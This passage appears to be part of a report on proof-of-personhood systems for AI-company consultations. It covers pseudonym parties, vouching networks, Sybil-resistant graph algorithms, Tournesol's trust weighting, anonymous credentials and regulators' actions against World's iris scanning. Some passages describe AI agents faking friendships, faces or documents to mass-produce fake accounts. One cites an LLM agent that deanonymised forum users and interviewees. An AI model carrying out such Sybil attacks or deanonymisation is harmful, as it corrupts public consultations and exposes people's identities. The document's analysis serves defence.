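World's Orb and passport chips both depend on secret keys that a company or government has to protect. Other methods need no such keys, body scans or state documents. Some rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once, and others on what people know about one another.

### Meeting in person

At a pseudonym party, each person inside when the doors close gets one anonymous token. Nobody shows identification, and people may wear masks, so security depends on guarding the doors and checking the published list of tokens against a headcount.

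Ford adapts the checks to the size of the event. A few dozen people can watch the organiser scan each phone, count heads and sign the list only if the numbers match. With hundreds, nobody can remember who has already been through, so people wait in a lobby and leave one at a time past a public running count. An event with thousands needs several exit lines, guards at the barriers and volunteers filming from every side. If a scan takes five seconds, 20 lines would need about 42 minutes to clear 10,000 people, and the barriers would have to hold all that time.

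When many towns take part, the most worrying fraud is an event that never happened. Corrupt organisers could publish 10,000 tokens along with AI-made videos of a crowd. Ford proposes a lottery that secretly picks volunteers from other towns to attend as ordinary participants and report back, so a volunteer sent to an invented event would find nobody there.

The practical limits are more serious. Each token lasts only until the next party, so anyone who misses one, such as a nurse on shift, a prisoner or someone too ill to travel, has no vote until they can attend another. Because every town must hold its event at the same moment, Ford suggests varying the hour or dividing the world into three groups of about eight time zones. With separate groups, however, people near a border between them could collect two tokens.

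For an AI company, low turnout would probably be the main problem. Few people would cross town every few months to earn a vote on how a chatbot handles politics, and those who did would not be typical users. Siddarth and colleagues suggest using conferences and civic ceremonies, where people already gather. An organiser could also draw a random sample from the published tokens, which would include far fewer duplicate or fake people than a list of email accounts.

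Some projects replace the large gathering with many small ones. Encointer sends its members to random groups of about four, which meet in different places at the same moment and confirm one another. Ford thinks this is weaker, because the system assigns accounts to groups without identifying who controls them. Suppose an attacker holds 10 per cent of the accounts. If members met in pairs, about a tenth of her accounts would be matched with another of hers, and both could report a meeting that nobody attended. In groups of four, the chance that all the others are hers falls to one in 1,000 (Ford's figure of 0.01 per cent looks like a slip). The rules on absence help her more. If members need to attend only half the meetings, one hired helper can keep two accounts active by alternating between them.

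### Vouching for people one knows

A vouching network relies on people who already know each other, so it needs no special gathering. Duniter, which runs the digital currency Ğ1, pays each member a small amount every day, so a second account would earn a second payment. A newcomer needs vouches from five members and must be within five links of certain well-connected members. Members promise to vouch only for people they have met, or know well enough to reach in several ways, such as by phone, email and video. These rules slow growth. Siddarth and colleagues counted 2,801 holders of the currency in September 2020, mostly in and around France.

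BrightID maps who knows whom. Its software scores each account by how well connected it is to a few trusted "seed" accounts. Newcomers can make connections at weekly online meetings. Each website that uses BrightID can choose its own seeds, so the same person may pass on one site and fail on another. In September 2020, 556 users had a positive score.

Proof of Humanity requires members to back their vouches with money. Kleros, an online dispute-resolution project, was still planning it when Siddarth and colleagues wrote their review. An applicant submits a video, and an existing member vouches for them by putting down a deposit. Anyone who shows that the applicant is fake or a duplicate can claim the deposit, and an online court settles disputes. The member who vouched also loses their own place, so members have a reason to be careful. But the video brings back the problem of AI-made faces,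 and a reward for exposing duplicates is useful only if somebody can recognise them.

Attackers may also try to keep people out, as happened at HumanityDAO, an earlier project whose members voted on applicants after looking at their social media profiles. It reached about 640 members and closed in January 2020 after several attacks, one of which made it too expensive for anyone new to apply.

Ford's main objection is that friends can confirm that a person exists but not that she has only one account, which a vote requires. She could collect five vouches from her choir and, under another name, five more from her climbing club, and nobody who vouched would have lied or been careless. To rule this out, people would have to pry into their friends' private lives, which Ford considers worse than the original problem.

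This also violates Douceur's simultaneity condition, because the woman can build her second account a month after the first. At a pseudonym party, she would have to be in two queues at once. Siddarth and colleagues reviewed seven projects, four of which rely mainly on vouching, and found no evidence that such networks resist several kinds of attack.

### Looking for clusters of fakes

Even if no single vouch can be trusted, the overall pattern of links may reveal fake accounts. The best-known defences based on this idea are SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008). Both assume that an attacker can create any number of fake accounts and link them all to one another, but must persuade a real person for each link outside that group. The fakes then form a dense cluster connected to everyone else by only a few links, which researchers call attack edges.

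SybilGuard traces a route from friend to friend, starting at each account. Each account follows a fixed rule for passing routes on, so any two routes that arrive over the same link continue along the same path. A member accepts a newcomer if their routes cross and the account where they cross has a record of the newcomer. Real people's routes spread widely and usually cross. Fake accounts' routes can reach real people only over the attack edges, where they merge. The accounts along a shared path can hold only a limited number of records, which limits how many fakes get accepted. SybilLimit uses many short routes instead of one long one, which lowers that limit.

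If the network has *n* honest members, the number of fakes that get in for each attack edge is at most of the order of

√n × log n for SybilGuard, and log n for SybilLimit.

With a million members, and ignoring constant factors, SybilGuard's guarantee allows about 14,000 fake accounts per attack edge, and SybilLimit's allows about 14. An attacker who wanted 500 accounts would need one real friend under SybilGuard and about 36 under SybilLimit. Both guarantees fail if there are too many attack edges, and by the same rough estimate the limit is about 72 for SybilGuard and 72,000 for SybilLimit.

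These limits are useful only if links to real people are scarce, which Ford doubted in 2020. Many people on social networks accept strangers, or follow back anyone who follows them, to raise their follower count. An attacker may also avoid building a cluster that can be detected. If one member in ten keeps a single spare account linked only to real people, fakes make up 9 per cent of all accounts.

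AI weakens the assumption further. One person might keep up 20 false friendships before losing track of them, while an AI agent can answer thousands of people every day and remember their birthdays. If it costs a dollar to win a stranger's acceptance, 36 links cost $36, and $72,000 buys enough links that SybilLimit's guarantees no longer hold. The real price is uncertain, but nothing in the proofs prevents it from falling.

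How well vouching works therefore depends largely on what counts as a link. An AI agent can't meet people in person, so links that people make only in person should stay hard for attackers to get. Duniter's rule is weaker because it also accepts people known through phone calls, emails and video, all of which AI can now imitate. BrightID's online meetings have the same weakness.

Graph methods can also reject real people. A village that signs up together, or a group of refugees who know only one another, may look much like a cluster of fake accounts. These methods require a record of who everyone's friends are, and Ford points out that the pattern of friendships can often identify people even without their names.

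### How Tournesol limits an account's weight

Duniter and SybilLimit either admit an account or reject it. Tournesol, a platform run by a Swiss association, lets everyone in but gives some accounts much less weight. It asks people to compare two YouTube videos and say, on a scale from −10 to 10, which should be recommended more widely. It recommends the videos with the best scores. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that calculates these scores. By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. The paper suggests that the same data could help train language models.

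The average video therefore appears in about 11 comparisons, and one person may have made several of them. With so few people rating each video, a handful of fake accounts could outnumber the real ones.

In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) base initial trust on email addresses. Anyone whose address belongs to an approved organisation, such as the World Health Organization, starts with a trust score of 1, and everyone else starts with 0. Gmail and Proton addresses don't count because anyone can open dozens of them. Addresses on a personal web domain don't count either, because the owner or a hacker could create as many as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that this rule excludes most potential contributors and doesn't guarantee an absence of fakes. It also makes employers and universities the authority on identity. A researcher with addresses at two approved universities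 could presumably open two fully trusted accounts.

Trust then spreads through vouches. If a user with trust *t* vouches for *k* people, each of them receives

0.8 × t / (5 + k),

and nobody's total can exceed 1. A fully trusted user who vouches for one friend gives her about 0.13. If he vouches for 100 accounts, each gets less than 0.01, and together they get 0.76. The 5 in the formula acts as five imaginary vouches. Without it, his second vouch would halve the value of his first, and people would be reluctant to vouch for anyone else.

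Fake accounts can vouch for more fakes, but each step passes on at most 80 per cent of the trust. The most that one fully trusted user can add to the whole system is therefore

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4.

Douceur showed that a few dishonest members can get any number of fake accounts admitted by vouching for them. They can still do so here, but the fakes have to share a fixed amount of trust. A corrupt account and its fakes can together hold at most as much trust as five honest members, so an attacker would need to control at least 100 trusted accounts to match the trust of 500 honest members. The easiest way to get those accounts may be to break into an approved organisation's email system, where each new address starts with a trust score of 1.

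Next, the software decides how much each person's opinion of a particular video should count. Tournesol's users wanted people without trust to have some say, so the software gives low-trust accounts a minimum weight. It sets that minimum so that the extra weight on any one video totals no more than

2 + 0.1 × T,

where *T* is the combined trust of everyone who rated it. No account can have a weight above 1.

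Suppose 20 fully trusted people and 10 honest newcomers with no trust rate a video. The newcomers are allowed 2 + 2 = 4 units of weight between them, or 0.4 each. If 990 fake accounts then rate the same video, the untrusted accounts together still have 4 of the 24 units, or one sixth, but each now has only 0.004. The attacker takes 99% of the newcomers' influence but can't reduce the trusted users' influence.

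### How far one account can move a score

Before combining opinions, the software converts each person's comparisons into scores using a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which Arena also uses to rank chatbots. Some people give extreme ratings more freely than others, so the software then puts the scores on a common scale, relying on the 100 most active users with a trust score of at least 0.1.

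The last important step is to combine the scores so that no single person can distort the result. An ordinary average fails because one extreme rating can move it any distance. The median, or middle rating, is usually safer, but if only the attacker has rated the video, the attacker's rating is the median.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, set a stricter standard, which they call Lipschitz resilience. Adding or removing one voter must never change any option's score by more than a fixed amount *L*. In symbols,

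|Voteₐ(θ) − Voteₐ(θ₋ₙ)| ≤ L

for every option *a*, every voter *n* and every possible set of ratings θ, where θ₋ₙ means the same ratings without voter *n*'s. It follows that *F* dishonest voters can move a score by at most F × L.

They show that neither the mean nor the median meets this standard, and offer a modified median that does. It is the value of *z* that makes

z² / (2L) + the sum of |z − θₙ| over everyone who rated the option

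as small as possible. The second part alone would give the ordinary median. One can picture each voter pulling the score towards their own rating, all with equal strength, while a spring pulls it back towards zero. A rating of −100 pulls no harder than a rating of −1. One extra voter adds one unit of pull, which can stretch the spring by at most *L*.

Tournesol sets *L* at 0.1. In the table, some honest people all rate a video 1, and then an attacker with full voting weight rates it −100.

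| Honest ratings of 1 | Mean | Median | Resilient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No score, then −100 | No score, then −100 | 0, then −0.1 |
| Four | 1, then −19.2 | 1, then 1 | 0.4, then 0.3 |
| Twenty | 1, then −3.8 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 |

The second row also shows that this protection limits honest users. Four people agree that the video deserves a 1, but its estimated score is only 0.4, and it reaches 1 only when ten people agree. A smaller *L* would weaken each attacker but require even more honest people to agree. In simulations by Hoang and colleagues with 30 users and 50 videos, a small *L* worked better against hostile users, while a larger one gave more accurate scores when most users were honest.

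Lipschitz resilience does not stop a Sybil attack without the limits on trust, because 500 accounts with full weight could still move a score by up to 50. An account's influence is at most *L* times its weight, so the 990 fakes in the earlier example, with nearly 4 units of weight between them, could move the score by at most about 0.4.

The two protections work particularly well on a video that no trusted user has rated. Low-trust accounts then share at most 2 units of weight, so they can raise the score to no more than 0.2. Tournesol displays a score *x* as 100x / √(1 + x²), which turns 0.2 into 19.6, and recommends only videos with a displayed score of at least 20. Even a million fake accounts couldn't get the video recommended by themselves. If one fully trusted user helped them, the total weight could reach 3.1, and the guarantee would no longer rule out a recommendation.

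The guarantee matters less on popular videos, because the total weight allowed to low-trust accounts grows with the number of raters. These accounts can hold at most about a tenth of the weight, so the score depends mostly on other users' ratings. Tournesol sets the score at the point that only about 20 per cent of the weighted ratings fall below, rather than at the median, so that a video which half the users love and half hate does badly. This makes it easier for fake accounts to lower a video's score than to raise it. If fakes with a tenth of the weight all rate a video very low, its score drops from the honest users' 20th percentile to about their 11th. If they all rate it very high, its score rises only to about the 22nd.

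Hoang and colleagues prove that the system's main parts are resilient, but not that the whole system is. An attacker might, for example, try to become one of the 100 users who set the common scale. The researchers' simulations also assume that everyone with an approved email address is honest. Users liked the new software, but that is little evidence of how it would withstand a serious attack.

### Who counts for less

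All these methods favour people who already have the right connections. On Tournesol, a self-employed translator with a Gmail address needs eight vouches to reach full trust, even if each comes from a fully trusted user who vouches for nobody else. If those users each vouch for five people, she needs 13. Someone who works for an approved organisation needs only to confirm an email address, so Tournesol fails Ford's equality test.

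People who keep their ratings private also lose influence. Tournesol lets people rate videos privately, which matters to someone who recommends a film critical of his employer or government. But outsiders can't check private ratings for signs of manipulation, so Tournesol gives them half the usual weight.

An organiser can offer people without connections another way to join. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (2025) describes TrustGraph, a network that grew from three trusted people and helps decide which projects receive grants. Twelve newcomers who knew nobody in the network were admitted after its operators reviewed evidence of their expertise. This suits a panel of experts, but it would exclude most of the people a public consultation is meant to reach. Evidence of expertise also doesn't show that someone has only one account.

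Unequal weights may be acceptable for recommending videos, where overlooking a good one does little harm. They are harder to defend in a vote on a chatbot's rules. In the example with 20 trusted users, each trusted user's opinion counts two and a half times as much as a newcomer's, and 250 times as much once the 990 fakes arrive.

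## How can people prove they are human without saying who they are?

Iris scans, passports and vouches from other people all reveal something about a voter. She may accept this when she enrols but not want that information attached to her opinion on how a chatbot should discuss her government. The personhood credential that Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024 is meant to keep her identity separate from her opinion.

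### The two requirements

The first requirement is that each issuer gives each person only one credential. The issuer must check at enrolment that the applicant doesn't already have one. People can steal or sell credentials, so the issuer must also make them expire or check from time to time that the original holder still has them.

The second is that nobody can link the pseudonyms a holder uses at different services, and the issuer doesn't learn that she has used the credential. The cryptography has to make the services' records useless for tracing her, because a government that issues credentials may be able to force services to hand over those records even if they promised not to share them.

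This protects only the credential. Adler and colleagues note that websites can still recognise people by their browsers, and someone who mentions her job and village in a comment may identify herself.

### Could AI defeat it?

Adler and colleagues think AI can't defeat such a system because it can't convincingly pass as a person offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography. They wrote this in August 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since.

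The first claim still looks right for applicants who must appear before an official, but not all enrolment happens in person. Adler and colleagues would accept a passport as evidence, since its holder must have dealt with an authority in person at some point. That is reasonable if the credential's issuer reads the passport's chip, but not if it accepts a photograph of it and a selfie, because AI can fake both. Whoever runs the AI can also pay real people to enrol.

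The second claim is harder to judge. It rested on the fact that neither people nor AI systems knew an efficient way to solve certain mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers. That is less reassuring now that AI has begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. The weaknesses it found in 2026 were in legacy methods, so they don't refute a claim about the best current ones. But old cryptography stays in use for a long time. Many passports are valid for ten years, and an issuer that relies on them also relies on whatever signature method the government used when it made them.

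The damage would depend on which part of the system broke. An attacker who could forge the issuer's approval could invent any number of voters. One who could work backwards from the pseudonyms could match people's votes across old polls, and a later upgrade wouldn't undo that. A company can reduce this second danger by deleting the pseudonyms after it has checked the count.

### One vote, step by step

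Suppose Maria wants to vote in a poll called "politics-2026". The method uses a hash function, written H, which turns any input into a code that looks random. The same input always gives the same code, but nobody can feasibly recover a long random input from its code.

1. Maria's phone picks a long random number, *k*, and keeps it secret.
2. The phone calculates C = H(k) and sends C to the issuer. Cryptographers call C a commitment, because it ties Maria to *k* without revealing it.
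3. The issuer checks her passport, marks its number as used and adds C to a public list. It doesn't need to record which entry is hers.
4. When Maria votes, her phone calculates a pseudonym for this poll, N = H(k, "politics-2026").
5. The phone sends the site her vote, N and a zero-knowledge proof that she knows a number *k* for which H(k) is on the list and H(k, "politics-2026") equals N.

Adler and colleagues sketch a similar design, and World's earlier protocol calculated its pseudonyms this way. According to WorldDAO's *Worldcoin protocol*, the phone hashed the user's private key together with a label for the app and the action.

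The table shows what the polls would receive, with invented codes that are much shorter than real ones.

| Event | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maria votes in "politics-2026" | 7f3a | Counted |
| Maria votes in "politics-2026" again | 7f3a | Refused |
| Jonas votes in "politics-2026" | e09d | Counted |
| Maria votes in "health-2026" | 41c8 | Counted |

Maria can't get a second vote by making up a new code, because she couldn't produce a valid proof for it. Copying *k* to ten phones doesn't help either, since all ten would produce the same code. But the site has to record each code it receives, or it would count the same proof every time it was submitted. Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking*, a guide for developers who use World ID, covers this step ("nullifier" is the cryptographers' name for such a code).

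To connect 7f3a with 41c8, someone would have to find *k*, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values if it is 256 bits long. The issuer has no shortcut, because it only saw C, and the proof doesn't reveal which entry on the list it refers to. Even an issuer that secretly noted which entry was Maria's could not find her vote. The list has to be long, though, because if it has only three entries, every vote comes from one of three known people.

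### Choosing what the site can link

The organiser decides how much the pseudonyms reveal by choosing the label that goes into the hash. If a company used the label "feedback" for every poll, Maria's code would always be the same, and the company would build up a record of all her opinions. Using a new label for each poll would prevent this, because her code would change each time.

The same method can limit how many ratings each person submits. If a leaderboard allows 20 a day, Maria's phone could hash *k* with the site's name, the date and a number from 1 to 20, and prove that the number is in that range. The site would then accept at most 20 ratings from her each day without knowing that any two came from the same person.

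That much privacy would rule out a filter for anomalous voting patterns like Arena's, which works only if the site's operators can tell which votes came from the same person. A code that stayed the same for a week would let them look for such patterns within the week, but not follow anyone for longer.

### Lost, stolen and expired credentials

If Maria loses her phone and has no backup, she loses *k* and needs a new credential. If the issuer never recorded which entry was hers, it can't cancel the old credential, so she could falsely report a loss and end up with two. An issuer that did record it can delete the right entry, but it holds more information about her. Adler and colleagues leave this choice to the issuer. They suggest backup codes, security questions or hardware tokens for recovery, and want the issuer to encrypt any identifying information it keeps.

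If Maria has already voted, cancelling her old credential doesn't stop her from voting again with the new one. Her new secret produces a new pseudonym, so the site can't tell that both votes come from one person. The organiser can prevent this by accepting only credentials that were on the list when the poll opened, but then someone who loses her phone before voting would miss that poll.

Expiry limits the harm from theft. Suppose thieves take over 1 per cent of credentials each year and nobody notices. If credentials last ten years, the average one is five years old, so thieves hold about 5 per cent at any time. If credentials last 90 days, thieves hold about 0.1 per cent. Short lifetimes also make recovery less urgent, because a person who loses her credential can soon get the next one. But they make everybody renew more often, and each renewal with a new secret creates the same risk of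 a double vote as a lost phone.

World's earlier IDs depended on the device a person had at enrolment. Version 4.0, released in April 2026, replaced this with accounts that people can recover and use on several devices, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Users can also change their keys. A system that allows this can't calculate pseudonyms from the key alone, because a person could then vote again with a new key.

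### More than one issuer

Adler and colleagues propose limiting how many credentials each person can get, while allowing several issuers. Issuers would need to know very little about people if credentials were unlimited, but the credentials would then do nothing against fake accounts. A single mandatory issuer would make duplicates rare, but people who distrusted it could not take part.

If *m* issuers don't compare records, Maria can get *m* credentials, each with its own secret, and vote *m* times, but no more.

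One person with five votes rarely changes the result, but a group might. In the opening example, honest voters split 4,900 to 4,600. If the site accepted credentials from five issuers, 76 people on the losing side could reverse the result by each using four spare credentials, adding 304 votes.

More generally, suppose that a fraction *a* of voters use *m* credentials each and everyone else uses one. The Sybil share is then

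s = a(m − 1) / (1 + a(m − 1)).

Under the voting rules that favour the status quo, fakes can block every change once *s* reaches one third, which happens when a(m − 1) is one half. Half of all voters would have to cheat if there are two issuers, a quarter if there are three, and one in eight if there are five. A site can make blocking harder by choosing issuers with few people in common, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

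### Why issuers can't simply compare records

Issuers could catch duplicates by comparing their lists of people, but some people choose one issuer to avoid dealing with another. If a charity and a government compared lists, the government would learn which of its citizens had gone to the charity. The combined list would also work much like the single central register that the proposal was meant to avoid.

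Replacing names with hashed passport numbers wouldn't hide much. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and find the matches. Maria's secret *k* is too long and random to guess this way, but two issuers can't compare random secrets.

In a better method, several independent servers each hold part of a key. Maria's phone disguises her passport number and sends it to the servers, which each apply their part of the key. The phone combines their answers into a code that is always the same for that passport number. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF*, which describes a version for web accounts such as Google's, explains that a single server holding the whole key could compute the code for every account and find out whose code was whose. A similar design by IPTF, published on the Ethereum website, also limits how often anyone can query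 the servers, so that outsiders can't try every number either.

Two issuers that used the same servers could refuse Maria a second credential without exchanging passport numbers. A poll could also calculate its pseudonyms from this code instead of from *k*, so that a replacement credential would give her the same pseudonym. But then, if enough of the servers' operators colluded, they could calculate anyone's code and identify that person's votes. The method also needs a number that both issuers can see, so it can't match a passport with an iris scan.

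### The European wallet

The European Union wants every citizen to have access to a digital identity wallet, a phone app for official documents. The wallet could give feedback sites a government-backed way to check people in 27 countries, but there is disagreement about whether it will keep them anonymous.

In the wallet's default formats, the issuer scrambles each fact about a person separately and signs the whole set. That person can then reveal their country, for example, while keeping their name scrambled. But the service also receives the issuer's signature, and the German institute HPI points out that this signature acts as a unique identifier. Two services that compare signatures can tell they dealt with the same person.

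One remedy is for the issuer to provide a batch of credentials with different keys and signatures, and for the wallet to use each one only once, so that services can't match them. HPI calls this rather costly, and it doesn't help if the issuer and a service work together, because the issuer can look up whom it gave each signature to. The wallet would therefore fail the second of Adler and colleagues' requirements.

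Single-use credentials also make it harder to count votes, because one person with fifty of them can look like fifty people. The site could prevent this by also asking for something that stays the same, such as a national identity number, but that would reveal who the voter is. Each voter needs a pseudonym that stays the same throughout one poll and isn't used anywhere else, which a batch of single-use credentials doesn't provide.

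The legal dispute is about one clause of the EU regulation, which says the wallet's technical framework must "enable privacy preserving techniques which ensure unlikeability". As DP Security Consulting (2026) notes, the last word should be "unlinkability". In *A Cryptographer's Feedback on the European Digital Identity Framework*, Partisia reads this as a requirement and objects that the detailed rules prescribe a format whose uses can be linked. In *Opening up 'Zero-Knowledge Proof' technology to promote privacy in age assurance*, Google says only that the regulation "encourages" countries to adopt such techniques. Because the clause says "enable", a government could argue that it has complied if the framework allows zero-knowledge proofs, even if its own wallet doesn't use them. Partisia's reading fits the purpose of the clause better, because these techniques can't ensure unlinkability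 unless wallets use them.

*SoK* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026), a survey of the available methods, describes two ways to fix the problem. Both use anonymous credentials, which let people prove facts about themselves without showing the credential. Cryptographers first proposed these credentials in the 1980s.

The first is to replace the issuer's signature with one designed for zero-knowledge proofs, but the security chips in current phones can't produce these proofs. Partisia warns that a holder could then extract the signature and share it with friends, which the chip is meant to prevent.

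The second approach keeps the ordinary signature, but the phone proves that it holds a valid one without showing it. This takes more computing, but issuers can keep signing as they do now. Google has published code for such proofs, which governments can build into their wallets. In the 2026 workshop paper *So Many Anonymous Credentials, So Little Adoption*, Moro considers this the most practical approach for now.

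Moro also explains why the wallet's designers haven't already made this change. Companies rely on stable identifiers to trace fraud and decide who pays for it, and they would bear the cost of a change that mainly benefits users. This explanation seems plausible, but Moro based it on technical documents and a theory of how institutions behave, and did not interview the people who made the decisions.

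Much of the system is also late. Every member state must launch a wallet by 24 December 2026, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In early December, a Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline and the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that the wallet is likely to arrive in the first half of 2027.

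The delay leaves some time to improve privacy. Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). One such group, epicenter.works, told the German parliament in October that the country's draft law lacked essential protections. In its written statement, *Digitale Identitätengesetz (DIdG)*, Lohninger and Zimmermann (2026) doubt that the planned wallet will be trustworthy enough to recommend to the public.

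### World's proof toolkit

World already uses proofs based on ordinary identity documents. On 2 September 2026 it announced the open-source release of ProveKit, software that creates zero-knowledge proofs on a phone or in a browser. The Block's *World open-sources ProveKit, a zero-knowledge identity proving toolkit* (2026) reports that the software can prove someone's age or nationality, or that they hold a valid identity document, without sending the document anywhere. Unchained's *World opens ProveKit to developers letting phones prove age without sharing IDs* found that the code had already been public since November 2024, with a full first version since May 2026.

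In the same week as the announcement, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that criminals were selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences, apparently taken from an identity-checking company. A service that receives only a proof never holds such scans, so they can't be stolen from it.

Speed used to be a serious obstacle to creating such proofs on a phone. In World's own tests, its ProveKit software took two or three seconds on an iPhone SE 3 and under 30 seconds on a cheap Android phone. Waiting half a minute is tolerable when casting a vote, but probably not when submitting each of 20 ratings a day. The security firm Least Authority has audited ProveKit, according to The Next Web's *World open-sources ProveKit to bring private ID checks to everyday smartphones*.

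ProveKit aims for 128-bit security, even against quantum computers. At that level, the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take a machine performing a billion billion steps a second about ten trillion years. But this security covers only the proof, so if someone could forge a government's signature on a passport, they could use ProveKit to produce a valid proof about a person who doesn't exist.

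For an AI company, the most useful feature may be the ability to check who is entitled to take part. For example, a company could limit a consultation to adults with Indian nationality and learn nothing else about them. To count each person only once, it would still need a pseudonym for each participant, and if that were calculated from the passport, someone with two passports could be counted twice.

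ProveKit also avoids a "trusted setup", a step in which the makers of some proof systems generate secret numbers that they must then destroy, because anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. World is considering support for another proof system, Groth16, in the next version because blockchains can check its proofs cheaply. Groth16 needs a trusted setup and doesn't resist quantum computers, so a developer who chose it would give up two of the current version's main protections.

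## What do identity checks cost in privacy and access?

A zero-knowledge proof hides only who is using a credential. People can still lose privacy when they enrol, or later through their internet connection or what they write. Anyone unable to enrol is excluded from giving feedback.

### What the issuer collects

An issuer has to collect something about people to tell them apart. If a criminal steals a scan of someone's driving licence, the owner can get a new licence. BayLDA (2025), the Bavarian data protection authority, considers iris data more sensitive because people can't change their eyes and because an iris code can single out one person without a name or address. It also objects that biometric data stop people from lying about who they are. Political dissidents may need to do so, and German law lets job applicants lie when an employer asks improper questions, such as whether they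 are pregnant.

From its launch in July 2023 until May 2024, World stored iris codes as plain text in a central database, and BayLDA reprimanded it for this. The foundation behind World replied that a thief could not have linked a code to a person, because the codes had no names attached and calculating one takes a secret algorithm and infrared pictures that ordinary cameras don't provide. BayLDA thought someone with the codes could still identify people from pictures online. The foundation's answer seems reasonable for typical snapshots, but cameras improve, and a stolen iris code would remain useful for decades.

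### What others see when someone votes

BayLDA also found that World received a user's IP address every time they used their World ID. The proof doesn't identify anyone, but an IP address often points to one household or office. If World logged addresses and times, and the feedback site recorded when each vote arrived, anyone with both records could try to match votes to addresses.

If people used World ID 1,000 times an hour, or about once every 3.6 seconds, a vote recorded to the exact second would usually match only one address. If the site recorded only the date, the vote could match any of that day's 24,000 uses. Voters could also send their proofs through a relay that hides their address. BayLDA's finding comes from an investigation that began in 2023, and World has since changed its protocol, so the current version may work differently.

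The feedback site can also be a privacy risk. Adler and colleagues warn that a dishonest site could ask people to upload a photo of their identity card, supposedly to renew their credential. They also expect some companies to steer users towards less private checks if credentials are awkward to use.

### What the answers reveal

People's answers can identify them even if the credential and the connection reveal nothing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can work out who wrote something. The system picks out details that might identify the author, searches for people who fit, then reasons about the best candidates to rule out false matches. With full internet access, an AI agent identified users of the forum Hacker News with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours.

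The agent also identified participants in Anthropic Interviewer, a project in which the company's AI interviews people about how they use AI. The agent needed only what participants had said. These interviews are very similar to the feedback an AI developer might collect.

A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. Suppose 100,000 people take part in a consultation, one in 100 is a nurse, and one in 1,000 lives in a particular town. If the two facts are unrelated, only about one participant will be a nurse from that town. Rewriting her comment in a neutral style would not hide her unless it also removed her job and town, but her job may be the reason the comment is useful.

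Votes alone can identify people. If 10,000 people answer 20 yes-or-no questions under fixed pseudonyms, someone who knows how a friend answered 14 of them could often find the other six answers, because 14 answers can form 16,384 combinations, more than the number of participants. This assumes each question splits people evenly and the answers are unrelated. Real opinions tend to be related, so a match would usually take more than 14 answers. An organiser can prevent this matching by using a new pseudonym for each question or by publishing only totals.

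### Action against World's iris scanning

Authorities in at least five countries have acted against World. BayLDA handled the main European case because World's only subsidiary in the European Economic Area is in Bavaria. GDPR in the table refers to the EU's data protection law.

| Country and date | Legal grounds | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, March 2024 | GDPR: too little information, collection from minors, no way to withdraw consent | Stop collecting data |
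| Germany, December 2024 | GDPR: no valid consent to keep iris data, no right to deletion, poor security until May 2024 | Delete existing iris data, obtain explicit consent, allow deletion |
| Brazil, January 2025 | Payment may undermine free consent; too little information | Stop paying for iris scans |
| Kenya, May 2025 | Data Protection Act and constitutional right to privacy: invalid consent, no adequate impact assessment, no registration | Delete all the data within seven days; stop collecting on these terms |
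| Philippines, September 2025 | Data Privacy Act: payment as undue influence, excessive collection | Stop all processing |

The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, used an emergency procedure to ban World's activity in Spain. The law firm Letslaw summarises the grounds. World asked Spain's High Court to suspend the ban, but the court refused because World could be compensated for lost income if it won, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin fights Spanish regulator's ban in court*. The AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024) announced that World had made a binding promise not to return before Bavaria's final decision.

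World has said it will challenge the German decision in court, according to a BayLDA press release (2024). The deadlines for deletion and the other changes start only once the decision is final, so a lawsuit could delay them for a long time. If World missed every deadline, the penalties set in the decision would total €440,000. That is much less than the $52 million the World Foundation raised in 2026, though BayLDA reserved the right to also impose fines.

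Brazil's data protection authority, ANPD, banned payment for iris scans but not the scans themselves. World appealed within days. In March 2025 it tried again with technical changes and a new legal basis for using the data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Tools for Humanity appealed ruling upholding suspension of financial compensation grants*. In ANPD's *VOTO Nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (2025), director Arthur Sabbat found too little evidence to let payments resume. Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* reports that the board upheld the ban on 6 August 2025.

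Kenya is the only country where officials have confirmed that World deleted the data. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reports that the data protection commissioner confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026. The notice came more than eight months after the judgment, which had given World seven days to delete the data.

The Philippine order is 66 pages long, according to BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*. World said it would ask the country's privacy commission to reconsider. Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025) reports that World complained the order came after a year of work on compliance and could deny millions of Filipinos protection from fraud.

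Like World, Yoti, which offers a digital identity app, is in trouble with regulators. The AEPD fined it €950,000. Yoti is withdrawing the app from Spain while it appeals, according to *Yoti withdrawing ID app from Spain to avoid undermining biometric security* (Burt, 2026).

### Can people freely consent if they are paid?

In Kenya, World gave people tokens worth about $50 for enrolling. More than 350,000 signed up within a week of the launch, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*. The High Court of Kenya ruled in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) that their consent was not free or informed. Poor people might have felt unable to refuse the money, and the local agents who ran the Orbs often installed the app and accepted its terms for them.

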